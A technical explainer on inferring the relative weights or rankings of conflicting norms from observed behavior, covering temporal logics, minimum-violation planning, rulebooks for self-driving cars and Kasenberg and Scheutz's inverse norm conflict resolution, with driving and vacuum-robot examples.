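# Inferring the relative weights and priorities of conflicting norms from observed behavior

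## What does it mean to infer the priority of one norm over another?

Inferring norm priorities means working out which norms a person or machine puts first by observing what they do when they cannot satisfy every norm at once. The result is a ranking of the norms or a numerical weight for each. Most of the research comes from robotics, automated driving and machine ethics, where engineers want machines to resolve these conflicts roughly as people do.

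Suppose a driver comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road with a solid center line. Three norms apply: make progress (P), keep clearance from the cyclist (C) and do not cross the line (L). She can break P by waiting behind the cyclist, C by squeezing past within her lane, or L by crossing the line. If she crosses the line, she breaks L when she could have broken P or C, so L ranks below both. Her choice doesn't show how she ranks C against P. A driver who would wait an hour rather than pass too close and a driver who would pass too close to save ten seconds could both have crossed the line here.

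Even this small inference is justified only if the driver saw all three options, each option broke exactly one norm, and she chose according to her priorities rather than because she was distracted.

### Norms as formulas

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in some context, provided that enough people in a community follow it and demand that others do. This demand separates norms, such as queuing, from habits, such as putting milk in coffee, which many people do but nobody insists on. The demand varies in strength, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and Malle and colleagues expect its strength to determine which norm takes priority when two conflict.

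Methods for inferring priorities mostly represent the instruction in a norm and leave out the community that demands it. They express each norm as a logical formula that states a requirement on behavior over time, and whoever lists the norms must decide beforehand whether anyone demands them.

The usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It starts from propositions that are true or false at each time step, such as "the car is over the line", and adds operators for time:

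- $G\,\varphi$, "always": $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step. The line norm L is $G\,\neg\mathit{overLine}$.
- $F\,\varphi$, "eventually": $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step. A first attempt at P is $F\,\mathit{pastCyclist}$.
- $\varphi_1\,U\,\varphi_2$, "until": $\varphi_1$ holds until $\varphi_2$ does. "Stay behind until the oncoming lane is clear" has this shape.

A formula is true or false of a whole sequence of steps, so it can express requirements such as "until" that can't be judged from a single step.

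LTL is too coarse for the cyclist example in two ways. A driver who follows the bicycle for twenty minutes and then passes still satisfies $F\,\mathit{pastCyclist}$, because "eventually" sets no deadline. And a norm against being too close doesn't distinguish a gap of 1.4 meters from a gap of ten centimeters. Signal temporal logic (STL) fixes both problems. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, describes STL as extending LTL with real-time and real-valued constraints. The progress norm can then be written as $F_{[0,10]}\,\mathit{pastCyclist}$, which requires the driver to be past the cyclist within ten seconds.

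STL also has a measure of how strongly a behavior satisfies or violates a formula, which Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) call robustness in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*. For a simple threshold, "$v$ is at least $\epsilon$", *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the robustness as $v-\epsilon$. "Always" takes the lowest value over its interval, and "eventually" takes the highest. Suppose C requires a gap of at least 1.5 meters throughout the pass. If the gap is 0.7 meters at its narrowest, the robustness is 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, even if the gap was wide enough at other moments. The corresponding violation score, which is zero when the driver keeps the norm, is 0.8.

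### When norms conflict

Malle and colleagues describe a norm conflict as a context in which every available action violates at least one norm that applies. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) starts from the logician Lou Goble's version, in which an agent ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, such a conflict implies that everything is obligatory. An artificial agent therefore needs a way to block that inference and a way to decide what to do.

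The outcome of an action on a real road is uncertain, so the definition has to allow for uncertainty. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (where the car, the cyclist and the oncoming traffic are), a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. Researchers who study norms add labels that record which propositions are true in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, based on the current state or the whole history so far.

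*Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) defines a norm conflict strictly, as a case where every policy has zero probability of satisfying all the norms. An agent that aims only to maximize that probability then has no basis for choosing one policy over another.

The strict form is fragile. Suppose there is a one in a hundred chance that the cyclist turns off into a side road within the ten seconds. Waiting would then have a 0.01 probability of satisfying all three norms, so by the strict definition there is no longer a conflict. An agent that maximized the probability of full compliance would always wait, even if it cared far more about progress than about the line. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid this by having the agent minimize its expected violation cost, a weighted total of how much it breaks each norm.

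### Weights against a ranking

A weight is a positive number that multiplies a norm's violation score before the scores are added up. Under a lexicographic ranking, the agent compares its options on the top norm first and considers the next norm only to break ties, so no amount of violation of a lower norm outweighs any violation of a higher one.

The cyclist example, with invented weights, shows the difference. The progress norm has a weight of 2 per minute of delay beyond the deadline, the clearance norm 5 per missing meter, and the line norm 0.5 per second spent across the line.

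| Option | Norm it breaks | Violation score | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, half a minute late | P | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wait, a minute and a half late | P | 1.5 | 3 |
| Cross the line for four seconds | L | 4 | 2 |
| Pass 0.8 meters too close | C | 0.8 | 4 |

With these weights, the driver waits if the delay will be half a minute and crosses if it will be a minute and a half. No lexicographic ranking produces this switch. A driver who ranks C first, then L, then P waits however long the delay is, and one who ranks C first, then P, then L crosses in both cases.

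So the conclusion that L ranks below C and P is a weaker claim about weights than about a ranking. Crossing to avoid the longer delay shows that her weighted penalty for four seconds over the line is smaller than for ninety seconds of lateness, and smaller than for 0.8 meters of missing clearance. The weights of 5 for clearance and 2 for progress don't show that clearance matters more to her, because they depend on the units. If clearance were measured in centimeters, its weight would be 0.05 and her behavior would be the same. Multiplying all the weights by a common factor also leaves her behavior unchanged, which is why Kasenberg and Scheutz constrain theirs to add up to one.

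Numerical weights can reproduce a ranking if each norm is either broken or kept, with no degrees of violation. *ScenicRules* assigns weights to the rules in a rulebook, a format introduced by Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* for sets of rules whose order may leave some pairs unranked. Each rule's weight is 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. For the ranking C, P, L, the weights are 4, 2 and 1, so breaking C alone counts for more than breaking both P and L. Weights no longer reproduce the ranking if violation scores can grow without limit, because a large enough breach of a low norm then outweighs a small breach of a high one.

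In weighted STL, weights enter through a minimum instead of a sum, so a combination of norms gets the lowest of its weighted robustness values. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, stress that, as a result, no choice of weights can rank a behavior that violates the specification above one that satisfies it. This guarantee is useful for safety, but it doesn't help in a true conflict, where every option violates the specification. In the cyclist example, the sum and the minimum agree because each option breaks one norm. They differ if the driver breaks both by squeezing past with a wheel over the line, because the sum counts both breaches and the minimum counts only the worse one.

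### Allowing for noisy choices

Real drivers do not take the cheapest option every time. Most methods allow for this with a logistic choice model, in which an option becomes more likely the larger its advantage. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it as a common account of many kinds of human feedback. With $V(a)$ for the weighted cost of option $a$, the probability of choosing $a$ is

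$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{-\beta V(a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{-\beta V(b)}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options. With only two options, $a$ and $b$, it reduces to

$$\Pr(a\text{ over }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(V(b)-V(a))}}$$

The general form goes by the name of Boltzmann and the two-option form by the names of Bradley and Terry.

The precision parameter $\beta$ sets how closely choices follow costs. At $\beta=0$ the driver is equally likely to choose any option. With $\beta=1$ and the longer delay from the table (costs of 3 for waiting, 2 for crossing and 4 for passing close), she crosses about 67% of the time, waits 24% and passes close 9%. At $\beta=5$ she crosses more than 99% of the time. As $\beta$ grows without bound, Jeon and colleagues note, each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option is at least as good as every alternative. The reasoning about the cyclist at the start assumed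 this noiseless case. With noise, one crossing is only evidence that L ranks lowest, and a driver who waits on Monday and crosses on Tuesday may have the same ranking on both days.

Choices alone cannot separate $\beta$ from the scale of the weights, because doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) concludes that any claim about the right $\beta$ is meaningless until the scale is fixed. He also examines when the exponential form is justified. With three or more options, it follows if better options get higher probability and the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their value. With two options, any increasing function of the difference would work, so the logistic curve is the modeler's choice for pairwise comparisons.

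The condition on the odds fails when options are near-duplicates. Pitis imagines eleven equally good responses, ten of which paraphrase each other, and the model gives those ten about 91% of the probability. In the driving example, splitting "wait" into "wait in second gear" and "wait in third gear" lowers the predicted share of crossings from 67% to 53% at $\beta=1$, though nothing about the driver has changed.

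The model also treats departures from the best option as uniform random noise rather than systematic bias, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out. Under this model, a driver who habitually overestimates the gap to the cyclist will look like one who cares little about clearance. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues for richer models of bounded rationality on similar grounds.

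### Why infer priorities at all

Kasenberg and Scheutz set the norm weights for a simulated cleaning robot by hand: 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not talking over people, 200 for avoiding damage to itself, and 40,000 for not injuring humans or letting them come to harm. The order looks sensible, but few designers could say why the weight for avoiding damage should be 200 rather than 2,000, and in a close conflict the choice determines what the robot does. Their later work on learning weights from demonstrations starts from this problem.

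Inverse reinforcement learning is an alternative that doesn't represent norms explicitly. It uses observed behavior to infer a reward function, a single score for states or actions that the behavior seems to maximize. Kasenberg and Scheutz object that when the demonstrator's norms conflict, this function may be a compromise between principles, and the result doesn't show the compromise. A system trained on the driver's behavior might learn to give a high score to being over the line beside a bicycle. If the law then changed to let drivers cross a solid line to overtake cyclists, an engineer with explicit norms could amend L without changing the others, but the single score has no separate part for L.

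Malle and colleagues add that an agent without representations of norms cannot recognize a conflict between them, let alone explain how it resolved one. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, go further, arguing that systems that represent norms explicitly are necessary for basic social coordination and moral reasoning between people and machines.

The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because a weighted sum of violation scores is itself a single number that a planner can treat as a negative reward. Reward functions can also have named parts. Jeon and colleagues, for example, use separate weights for avoiding a rug, not getting it dirty and reaching a goal. Formulas add the ability to express requirements that unfold over time, in terms close to those people use when they justify themselves. However, someone must provide the list of candidate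 norms before learning starts, and behavior alone is a poor source for that list. Malle and colleagues observe that complying with a prohibition usually produces no visible behavior. They also note that many people on a hot beach eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only the queuing follows a norm. They count the greater uniformity of queuing as a clue, but consider the critical evidence to be how the behavior disadvantages the person and benefits others.

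### Three kinds of evidence

The first kind of input is demonstrations, which are records of what someone actually did, such as the crossing. Jeon and colleagues describe a demonstration as a choice from an implicit set of everything the person could have done, and warn that an observer may get that set wrong. If a van parked across the lane just behind the cyclist had made it impossible to squeeze past, the crossing would carry no information about C.

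Pairwise judgments make the set of options explicit. A person sees two behaviors, say a clip of a car waiting and a clip of a car passing too close, and picks the better one. That choice directly compares C with P, the pair whose order the crossing did not settle. A longer ranking of clips breaks down into such pairs.

The remaining input is answers to dilemmas, which are constructed norm conflicts that a person is asked to resolve. For example, if a concrete barrier replaces the center line, the driver can only wait or squeeze past. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a learning agent could compose such cases itself, choosing those that would teach it most about a person's values, and that explicit norms make the cases easier to generate. They imagine worlds with "bizarre dynamics and properties", which would isolate a pair of norms but ask the person about situations she has never faced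 while driving.

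## How does an agent with ranked norms choose when it cannot obey them all?

An observer can infer priorities from demonstrations, pairwise judgments and answers to dilemmas only by assuming something about how priorities produce choices. A standard assumption is that the demonstrator does minimum-violation planning, which means she picks the behavior that breaks her norms least, given their weights or ranking. Roboticists developed this kind of planning to control machines, so they start from known priorities and compute the behavior. A learner uses the same model to infer the priorities from observed behavior.

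### Counting the steps that break a norm

Kasenberg and Scheutz measure a violation by how much of a behavior one would have to delete for the norm to hold. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions, and let $\tau\setminus J$ be what remains after cutting out the time steps in a set $J$. The violation cost of $\tau$ for a norm $\varphi$ is

$$\mathrm{Viol}_\varphi(\tau)=\min_{J\,:\,\tau\setminus J\,\models\,\varphi}\;\sum_{t\in J}\gamma^t$$

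where $\models$ means "satisfies" and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later steps count for less. If the trajectory already satisfies the norm, there is nothing to delete and the cost is zero.

Suppose each step lasts a second and the driver overtaking the cyclist is over the center line from step 3 to step 6. Deleting those four steps makes "never over the line" true with the smallest penalty, $\gamma^3+\gamma^4+\gamma^5+\gamma^6$, or 3.82 if $\gamma$ is 0.99. Deletion also works for deadlines, which LTL can express by counting steps with another operator, "next". If she should be past the cyclist by step 10 but gets past at step 15, deleting five of the steps she spent waiting makes her meet the deadline, so the penalty is roughly the number of seconds she was late.

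The discount factor keeps the total finite when an agent breaks a norm forever. Without it, any two behaviors that break some norm infinitely often would have infinite totals, and the agent couldn't compare them. With $\gamma=0.99$, breaking a norm at every step from now on gives a total of $1/(1-0.99)=100$.

An agent with several norms works out the deletions for each norm separately, then adds up the weighted costs. A second spent over the line therefore counts against the line norm but not the clearance norm.

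### From norms to a plan

The formula scores a finished trajectory, but an agent has to choose before it knows the outcome. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore have the agent decide what to delete as it goes. At every step, it takes an ordinary action, such as steering left, and also chooses whether to "keep" or "suspend" each norm. Suspending a norm means ignoring the current step when evaluating that norm, and it adds a penalty equal to the norm's weight.

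To know what a norm requires, the agent must remember the relevant part of the past. It does this with a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite machine that a standard algorithm can build from any LTL formula. At each step, the automaton reads which propositions are true and updates its state. A run satisfies the formula if it visits certain automaton states infinitely often and certain others only finitely often.

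The automaton for "stay behind until the oncoming lane is clear" needs only three states: waiting, released and broken. It remains in "waiting" while the driver stays behind and the lane is occupied, and moves permanently to "released" when the lane is clear. If she pulls out too early without suspending the norm, the automaton moves permanently to "broken". If she suspends the norm for that step, she incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight and the automaton stays in "waiting", as though the step had not happened.

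The agent plans over a product state space, in which each state combines a state $s$ of the world with the current state of every norm's automaton, $q=(q_1,\dots,q_N)$. The best action may depend on history, such as whether the lane was clear five seconds ago. The product state includes that history, so the policy can depend only on the current product state.

The expected cost of taking action $a$ and then acting as well as possible satisfies

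$$V(s,q,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{\tilde a\in\{0,1\}^N}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\tilde a_i+\gamma\min_{a'}V(s',q',a')\right]$$

The outer sum averages over the states $s'$ that the action might lead to. Once the agent sees which state has occurred, it chooses which norms to suspend ($\tilde a_i=1$) and which to keep ($\tilde a_i=0$), and incurs the weights of the suspended norms as a penalty. A suspended norm's automaton stays in its current state, and the others advance, which gives $q'$. The last term is the discounted cost of the best continuation. This is the Bellman equation from standard planning theory with an added choice of which norms to suspend. Value iteration solves it by starting from rough guesses for $V$ and recomputing them from the equation until they converge. The agent then takes an action with the lowest $V$, and a logistic choice model can use the same $V$ as its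 cost.

At each later step, the agent also reconsiders which past steps to count as suspended, because a step of waiting may look harmless until a deadline has passed.

Deleting steps can't repair every violation. If a norm requires the driver to pass the cyclist eventually, with no deadline, and she never can, the norm stays violated no matter which steps are deleted. Kasenberg and Scheutz then assign every action the maximum penalty, as if the agent broke every norm forever. This brings back the problem they set out to solve, because when all actions carry the same penalty, a single unsatisfiable norm leaves the agent with no reason to obey the others. Norms that require something to hold "always" don't cause this problem, since an agent can suspend them one step at a time.

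Norms that require an event to happen repeatedly raise a smaller difficulty, because a plan that keeps postponing the event can have the lowest cost even though it never satisfies the norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest an occasional random action to prevent this, though in their tests a stricter selection among the lowest-cost actions was enough.

### What the weights do for a vacuum robot

The demonstration uses the cleaning robot, with weights of 1 (dirt), 5 (interruption), 200 (damage to itself) and 40,000 (human injury). The robot works in two rooms, and the discount factor is 0.99. A simulated human changes rooms with probability 0.125 at each step and makes a new mess with a probability that is usually 0.2.

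Even when the cleaning norm is its only norm, the robot cannot fully obey it, because the human keeps making messes and the battery runs down. The robot vacuums for as long as it can and then docks to recharge, which suspends the norm for a while but keeps a flat battery from ending the cleaning permanently.

The other scenarios involve real trade-offs. In one, a puddle would damage the robot if it vacuumed, but the puddle evaporates in three steps. In another, one room has broken glass on the floor, which would damage the robot and injures the human each time they walk in. The last scenario also has the glass, but the robot can warn the human, who may be on the phone.

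| Scenario | Option | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Puddle | Wait three steps (1 + 0.99 + 0.9801) | 2.97 |
| Puddle | Vacuum it | 200 |
| Glass, no warning possible | Ignore it for one step (1 + 40,000 × 0.125) | 5,001 |
| Glass, no warning possible | Vacuum it | 200 |
| Glass, warning possible | Warn, then leave it forever (5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 100) | 103.96 |
| Glass, warning possible | Vacuum it | 200 |

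So the robot waits until the puddle is gone, sacrifices itself for the human when it has no other way to protect them, and interrupts the phone call when it can. The 0.8 in the last calculation is the chance that the human is still on the phone when the robot arrives.

The exact weights mostly don't affect what the robot does here. Any damage weight above 2.97 would make it wait for the puddle to dry, and any injury weight above 1,592 would make ignoring the glass for even one step worse than vacuuming it. An observer who watched these scenes would learn little more than rough bounds on the weights.

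The choice in the last scenario is closer and depends on the discount factor. Almost all of the 103.96 is the penalty for leaving the room dirty forever, which discounting caps at 100. With $\gamma=0.995$ the cap is 200, so the total for warning and leaving would be about 204 and the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. An observer might conclude that it gave damage less weight than the first robot did, although the two had identical weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable. As alternatives, they mention planning over a fixed number of steps, which is similarly short-sighted, and minimizing the average penalty per step, under which a temporary violation doesn't matter at all.

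### Ranking instead of weighing

A robot that ranked injury first, then damage, then interruption, then dirt would make the same choices in all these scenarios. The two designs differ when a serious violation is very unlikely. Suppose the robot can't give a warning and the chance of the human changing rooms is one in 100,000 per step. Leaving the glass on the floor forever gives the weighted robot a penalty of about 140 (100 for dirt and 40 for the risk of injury), so it leaves the glass and stays undamaged. A robot that ranks expected violations lexicographically still destroys its own parts to remove the risk, however small that risk is.

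The early lexicographic planners avoided this problem by assuming that each action has only one possible outcome. In *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*, Tůmová, Hall and colleagues (2013) considered a car that can reach its goal only by temporarily breaking rules such as "always stay in the right lane" or "do not enter the sidewalk". Their algorithm finds a route that breaks only the lowest-priority rules, for the shortest possible time.

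Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, applied the same idea to a car moving through continuous space. They too score a trajectory by the lowest-scoring set of steps to erase, but they weight each erased step by its duration in real time and don't discount. They sort the rules into priority classes. The planner adds up the scores within each class, weighted by a number attached to each rule, and keeps each class's total as a separate entry in a list. For example, a car that never touches an obstacle but spends a minute out of its lane gets (0, 60). The planner compares two lists at the first entry where they differ, so it prefers (0, 60) to (1, 0), and would do so even if the 60 were 6,000.

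The planner considers only trajectories that reach the goal, so reaching it is not on the list. It picks the trajectory with the lowest list of violations and, if several tie, the quickest of them. A car planned this way would follow the cyclist for twenty minutes if the cyclist was eventually going to turn off, because following breaks no rule and time matters only in a tie. To get a driver who becomes impatient, a designer has to make progress one of the rules and rank it above the line norm.

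Combining priority classes with weights is common. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines a prioritized safety specification as a hierarchy of temporal-logic rules, each with a weight. Kasenberg and Scheutz start from a similar idea, ordering norms by priority and weighting those that tie or that the order doesn't compare, but their planner uses only weights. For smooth vehicle control, *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) handles a given priority structure by solving a series of optimal control problems. The method can also check a proposed maneuver against the prioritized rules and pass or fail it.

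### Rulebooks

All these planners need to know how every pair of classes compares. Censi and colleagues, who developed rulebooks for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy, wanted a format that could leave some comparisons unspecified.

A rule in a rulebook is a function $r$ that gives every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more. An outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road as well as the car's own. The function can be learned from data, or take any other form, but Censi and colleagues advise choosing one that scores worse violations higher. If a speed-limit rule scores 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that must speed has no reason to speed less. It has a reason if the rule scores the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies,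 so that a car that can't avoid a crash still brakes. The car should take the least terrible outcome even when every outcome is terrible, so no problem counts as infeasible.

The priority relation on the rules is a pre-order, which means that every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Given two rules, one can rank above the other, they can rank equally, or they can be unranked relative to each other.

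To compare outcomes $x$ and $y$, look at every rule that $x$ breaks worse than $y$. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if each of these rules has a higher-ranked rule that $y$ breaks worse than $x$:

$$x\lesssim y\iff\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x)>r(y)\text{ there is } r'>r \text{ with } r'(x)<r'(y)$$

The rulebook does not determine the choice if neither outcome is at least as good as the other. If the rules form a single chain, the comparison is lexicographic.

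Censi and colleagues illustrate this with an obstacle in the car's lane and four possible trajectories, much like the choices behind the cyclist.

| Trajectory | Blocked | Too close to obstacle | Crosses lane boundary | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | longer |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | longer still |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | longest |

Suppose the blockage rule ranks highest and length lowest, with clearance and lane keeping between them and unranked against each other. Trajectory a is then worst, because it is the only one that leaves the car blocked. Trajectory c beats d, because they differ only in length. Trajectory b breaks the clearance rule and c breaks the lane rule, and no higher rule separates them, so the planner may choose either. Ranking lane keeping above clearance gives the order b, c, d, a from best to worst, and the opposite ranking gives c,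 d, b, a. In runs on a test car, the planner kept the car in its lane under the first ranking and crossed the boundary to leave more room under the second.

For two rules on their own, it makes no difference to this comparison whether they rank equal or are unranked. In both cases, an outcome that is worse on one rule and better on the other is neither better nor worse overall. The difference is in how a designer may later edit the rulebook. There are three edits that keep every strict preference the rulebook already expresses:

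- adding priority relations, for instance to rank two unranked rules
- merging equal-ranked rules into one, with any function that strictly increases in each score, such as a weighted sum
- adding a new rule below all the existing ones

A new rule anywhere else can overturn earlier preferences. If a comfort rule were added above lane keeping, for example, a smooth trajectory that crossed the boundary could beat a jerky one that stayed in its lane. Priorities can also change behavior in ways that are hard to foresee. In one experiment, the planner's input showed two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 meters ahead, too close for it to stop. With a single rule against collisions, it swerved into the oncoming lane because that gave it more distance to brake before hitting the vehicle there. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, it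 stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

Merging norms reintroduces weights. In a lane-change experiment, Censi and colleagues added the penalty for changing lanes close to an intersection to a constant times the penalty for turning, and changing the constant changed the car's path. They write that nuTonomy's production rulebooks had about 15 rules and estimate that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups. A learner observing such a car would have to recover the order of the groups and perhaps the weights within them.

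### When weights can stand in for a ranking

Most planners and learning methods use weighted sums, so it would be convenient to convert any ranking into weights. *ScenicRules* does this with powers of two for norms that are either kept or broken. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) also planned with norms of this kind in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*. They gave each LTL formula a reward, which the robot earns if its whole trajectory satisfies the formula, and looked for the trajectory with the highest total. The trajectory that earns the most reward also forgoes the least, so each reward acts as the weight for violating its formula.

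The powers of two work for any strict order. A norm with $m$ others below it has weight $2^m$, and the weights of those lower norms together come to

$$2^{0}+2^{1}+\dots+2^{m-1}=2^m-1$$

which is one less than $2^m$. Breaking the norm therefore always costs more than breaking everything below it, and the weighted sum agrees with the ranking. Whole-number weights can't be any smaller and still guarantee this. They grow quickly: with 200 rules in a single chain, the top weight would be about $8\times10^{59}$. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps 53 binary digits, so from the 54th rule on, the lowest rule can vanish in rounding.

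A sum also ranks options that the rulebook leaves unranked. In the obstacle example, this scheme gives clearance and lane keeping a weight of 2 each, because each has only the length rule below it. Trajectories b and c then have equal totals on these two rules, so the scheme selects the shorter one, even though the rulebook ranks neither above the other.

The scheme fails when violation scores are unbounded, however large the weights are. Suppose a higher norm has weight 10 and a lower one has weight 1. Violating the higher norm by one unit adds a penalty of 10, while eleven one-unit violations of the lower norm add 11. The agent therefore breaks the higher norm, contrary to the ranking. Raising the higher weight to 1,000 only raises the number of lower-norm violations needed to 1,001. Even at that weight, a 0.01-unit violation of the higher norm has a penalty of only 10, so eleven one-unit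 violations of the lower norm again outweigh it.

Weights can reproduce the order of two norms only if the lower norm has a largest possible score $M$ and the higher norm has a smallest nonzero score $\epsilon$. The higher norm's weight must then be more than $M/\epsilon$ times the lower norm's weight.

Discounting sets the upper limit for the vacuum robot. No norm's violation cost can exceed 100 before weighting, so dirt, with a weight of 1, can never have a weighted cost above 100. One step of damage now has a weighted cost of 200, which always outweighs dirt. But talking over people forever would have a weighted cost of 500, so the robot would accept a step of damage to avoid it, even though damage has the higher weight. Discounting also removes the lower limit, because a violation far enough in the future has a cost close to zero. A certain human injury 528 steps away has a weighted cost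 slightly below 200, so the robot would let it happen if the only way to prevent it was to accept one step of damage now. The weights of 40,000 for injury and 200 for damage therefore guarantee priority for human safety only over a short enough horizon.

### Whether longer violations are worse

Counting steps assumes that how bad a violation is depends mainly on how long it lasts. Kasenberg and Scheutz call this the critical assumption of their measure and say it probably fails for real moral norms, but they expect their approach to work with other measures.

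Counting the time steps in which a norm is violated works well for some norms. Four seconds over the line seem about twice as bad as two. The count works poorly for the clearance norm because it ignores how narrow the gap was, and it hardly works at all for collisions, since a bump and a fatal crash may each take a single step.

The length of a time step also affects how violations compare. If a designer changes the simulation from one-second to half-second steps, the four seconds over the line count as eight violations instead of four, while a one-step collision still counts as one. The collision then counts for half as much relative to the line, even though the weights are the same. Multiplying each violation by its real duration, as Reyes Castro and colleagues do, keeps the score for the line constant, but makes a momentary event count for less as the steps get shorter.

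These choices affect what a learner infers. Suppose a driver cares about distance and passes cyclists quickly but very wide. A model that measures only time has no term for the extra room she leaves, so it has to explain her behavior with another weight, perhaps a low one for crossing the line. Rulebooks reduce the problem by letting the designer choose a suitable score for each rule, but the designer still has to know, before learning begins, what people find bad about breaking each one.

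### What planning costs

Kasenberg and Scheutz found that their planner's running time grows exponentially with the number of norms, and in 2018 they judged the planner impractical for real systems. Each norm multiplies the number of product states by the number of states in its automaton, and doubles the number of combinations of "keep" and "suspend" to consider at each step. nuTonomy's 15 rules would give 32,768 combinations, and 200 rules would give about $1.6\times10^{60}$. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest using heuristics to pick out the few norms likely to matter in a given situation.

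Even when each action has a certain outcome, the combined automaton still grows as rules are added, since Reyes Castro and colleagues also merge the automata of all the rules into one. Their sampling method deals with the continuous space the car moves through. The planner with rewards by Tůmová and colleagues searches for a strategy only once, instead of trying every subset of the specifications in turn. The computation is a greater burden for a learner than for a robot, because the learner has to work out what the demonstrator would have done under many different weights.

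A norm of the form "always $p$", where $p$ is something the agent can check in the current state, requires no memory. The agent suspends the norm at exactly those steps where $p$ is false and incurs the norm's weight each time, as it would an ordinary penalty on states. Three of the vacuum robot's four norms have this form. Norms that depend on what happened earlier, such as "stay behind until the lane is clear", add to what the agent must remember.

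## How can weights be recovered from demonstrations?

Kasenberg and Scheutz's inverse norm conflict resolution recovers weights by running their planner repeatedly. It starts with arbitrary weights, works out how an agent with those weights would act, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between that and the demonstrated behavior.

The method needs a model of the environment, a finite list of candidate norms and some recorded trajectories. It returns one non-negative weight per norm, and the weights sum to one.

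### From recordings to an observed policy

A recording of a drive lists where the car was and what the driver did at each step, but the planner works with product states. The learner therefore adds the state of every norm's automaton to each step. Kasenberg and Scheutz call this lifting the trajectory into the product space, a procedure from their earlier paper, *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017). After lifting, the same position on the road is a different product state when the automaton is in "waiting" than when it is in "released".

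For each product state, the learner then lists every action the demonstrator took there. It assumes she acts optimally by her own norms, so each of these actions must have been among the best available. The observed policy $\pi^o$ gives the listed actions equal probability. In states she never reached, it gives equal probability to all actions.

This step discards how often the demonstrator took each action. If a driver crosses the line on ninety-nine mornings and waits on one, in the same product state, her observed policy is half crossing and half waiting. That does no harm if the demonstrator is a planner that takes only optimal actions, because any two actions it takes in the same state must be equally good. With a human driver, a single lapse would count as much as her usual behavior.

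### Measuring the mismatch

The learner also needs a prediction for each set of weights $w$. Let $v_w(s,a)$ be the list of expected violation costs, one per norm, if the agent takes action $a$ in product state $s$ and then follows the best plan for $w$. The predicted policy is the logistic choice model from before, with the weighted total of these costs as its input:

$$\pi_w(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{-\beta\,w\cdot v_w(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{-\beta\,w\cdot v_w(s,b)}}$$

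Kasenberg and Scheutz use this model as a smooth approximation of the optimal policy, not because they think the demonstrator is noisy. The optimal policy usually switches abruptly from one action to another as the weights change, which leaves the learner no gradient to follow. It also gives some actions zero probability, and the mismatch measure they use is undefined if the demonstrator took one of those actions.

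That measure is relative entropy, also known as Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$C_w(s)=\sum_a \pi^o(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi^o(a\mid s)}{\pi_w(a\mid s)}$$

The relative entropy is zero when the two policies agree in state $s$ and grows as they diverge. In the cyclist example, with the invented weights and the longer delay, the model at $\beta=1$ predicted that the driver would cross the line 67% of the time. If she always crossed, the relative entropy would be $\log(1/0.67)$, or about 0.41. At $\beta=5$, the same weights predict crossing more than 99% of the time, and the relative entropy drops below 0.01.

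The quantity to minimize is the discounted sum of these mismatches along the path that the observed policy would take:

$$\mathrm{Obj}(w)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^o}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,C_w(s_t)\right]$$

A wrong prediction therefore counts more in states that the demonstrator reaches early or often. States that appear in no recording contribute nothing, because the observed policy there is only a placeholder.

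### Adjusting the weights

To improve the weights, the learner needs to know how the mismatch changes as each weight changes. Kasenberg and Scheutz use

$$\nabla_w C_w(s)\approx\beta\left[\sum_a\pi^o(a\mid s)\,v_w(s,a)-\sum_a\pi_w(a\mid s)\,v_w(s,a)\right]$$

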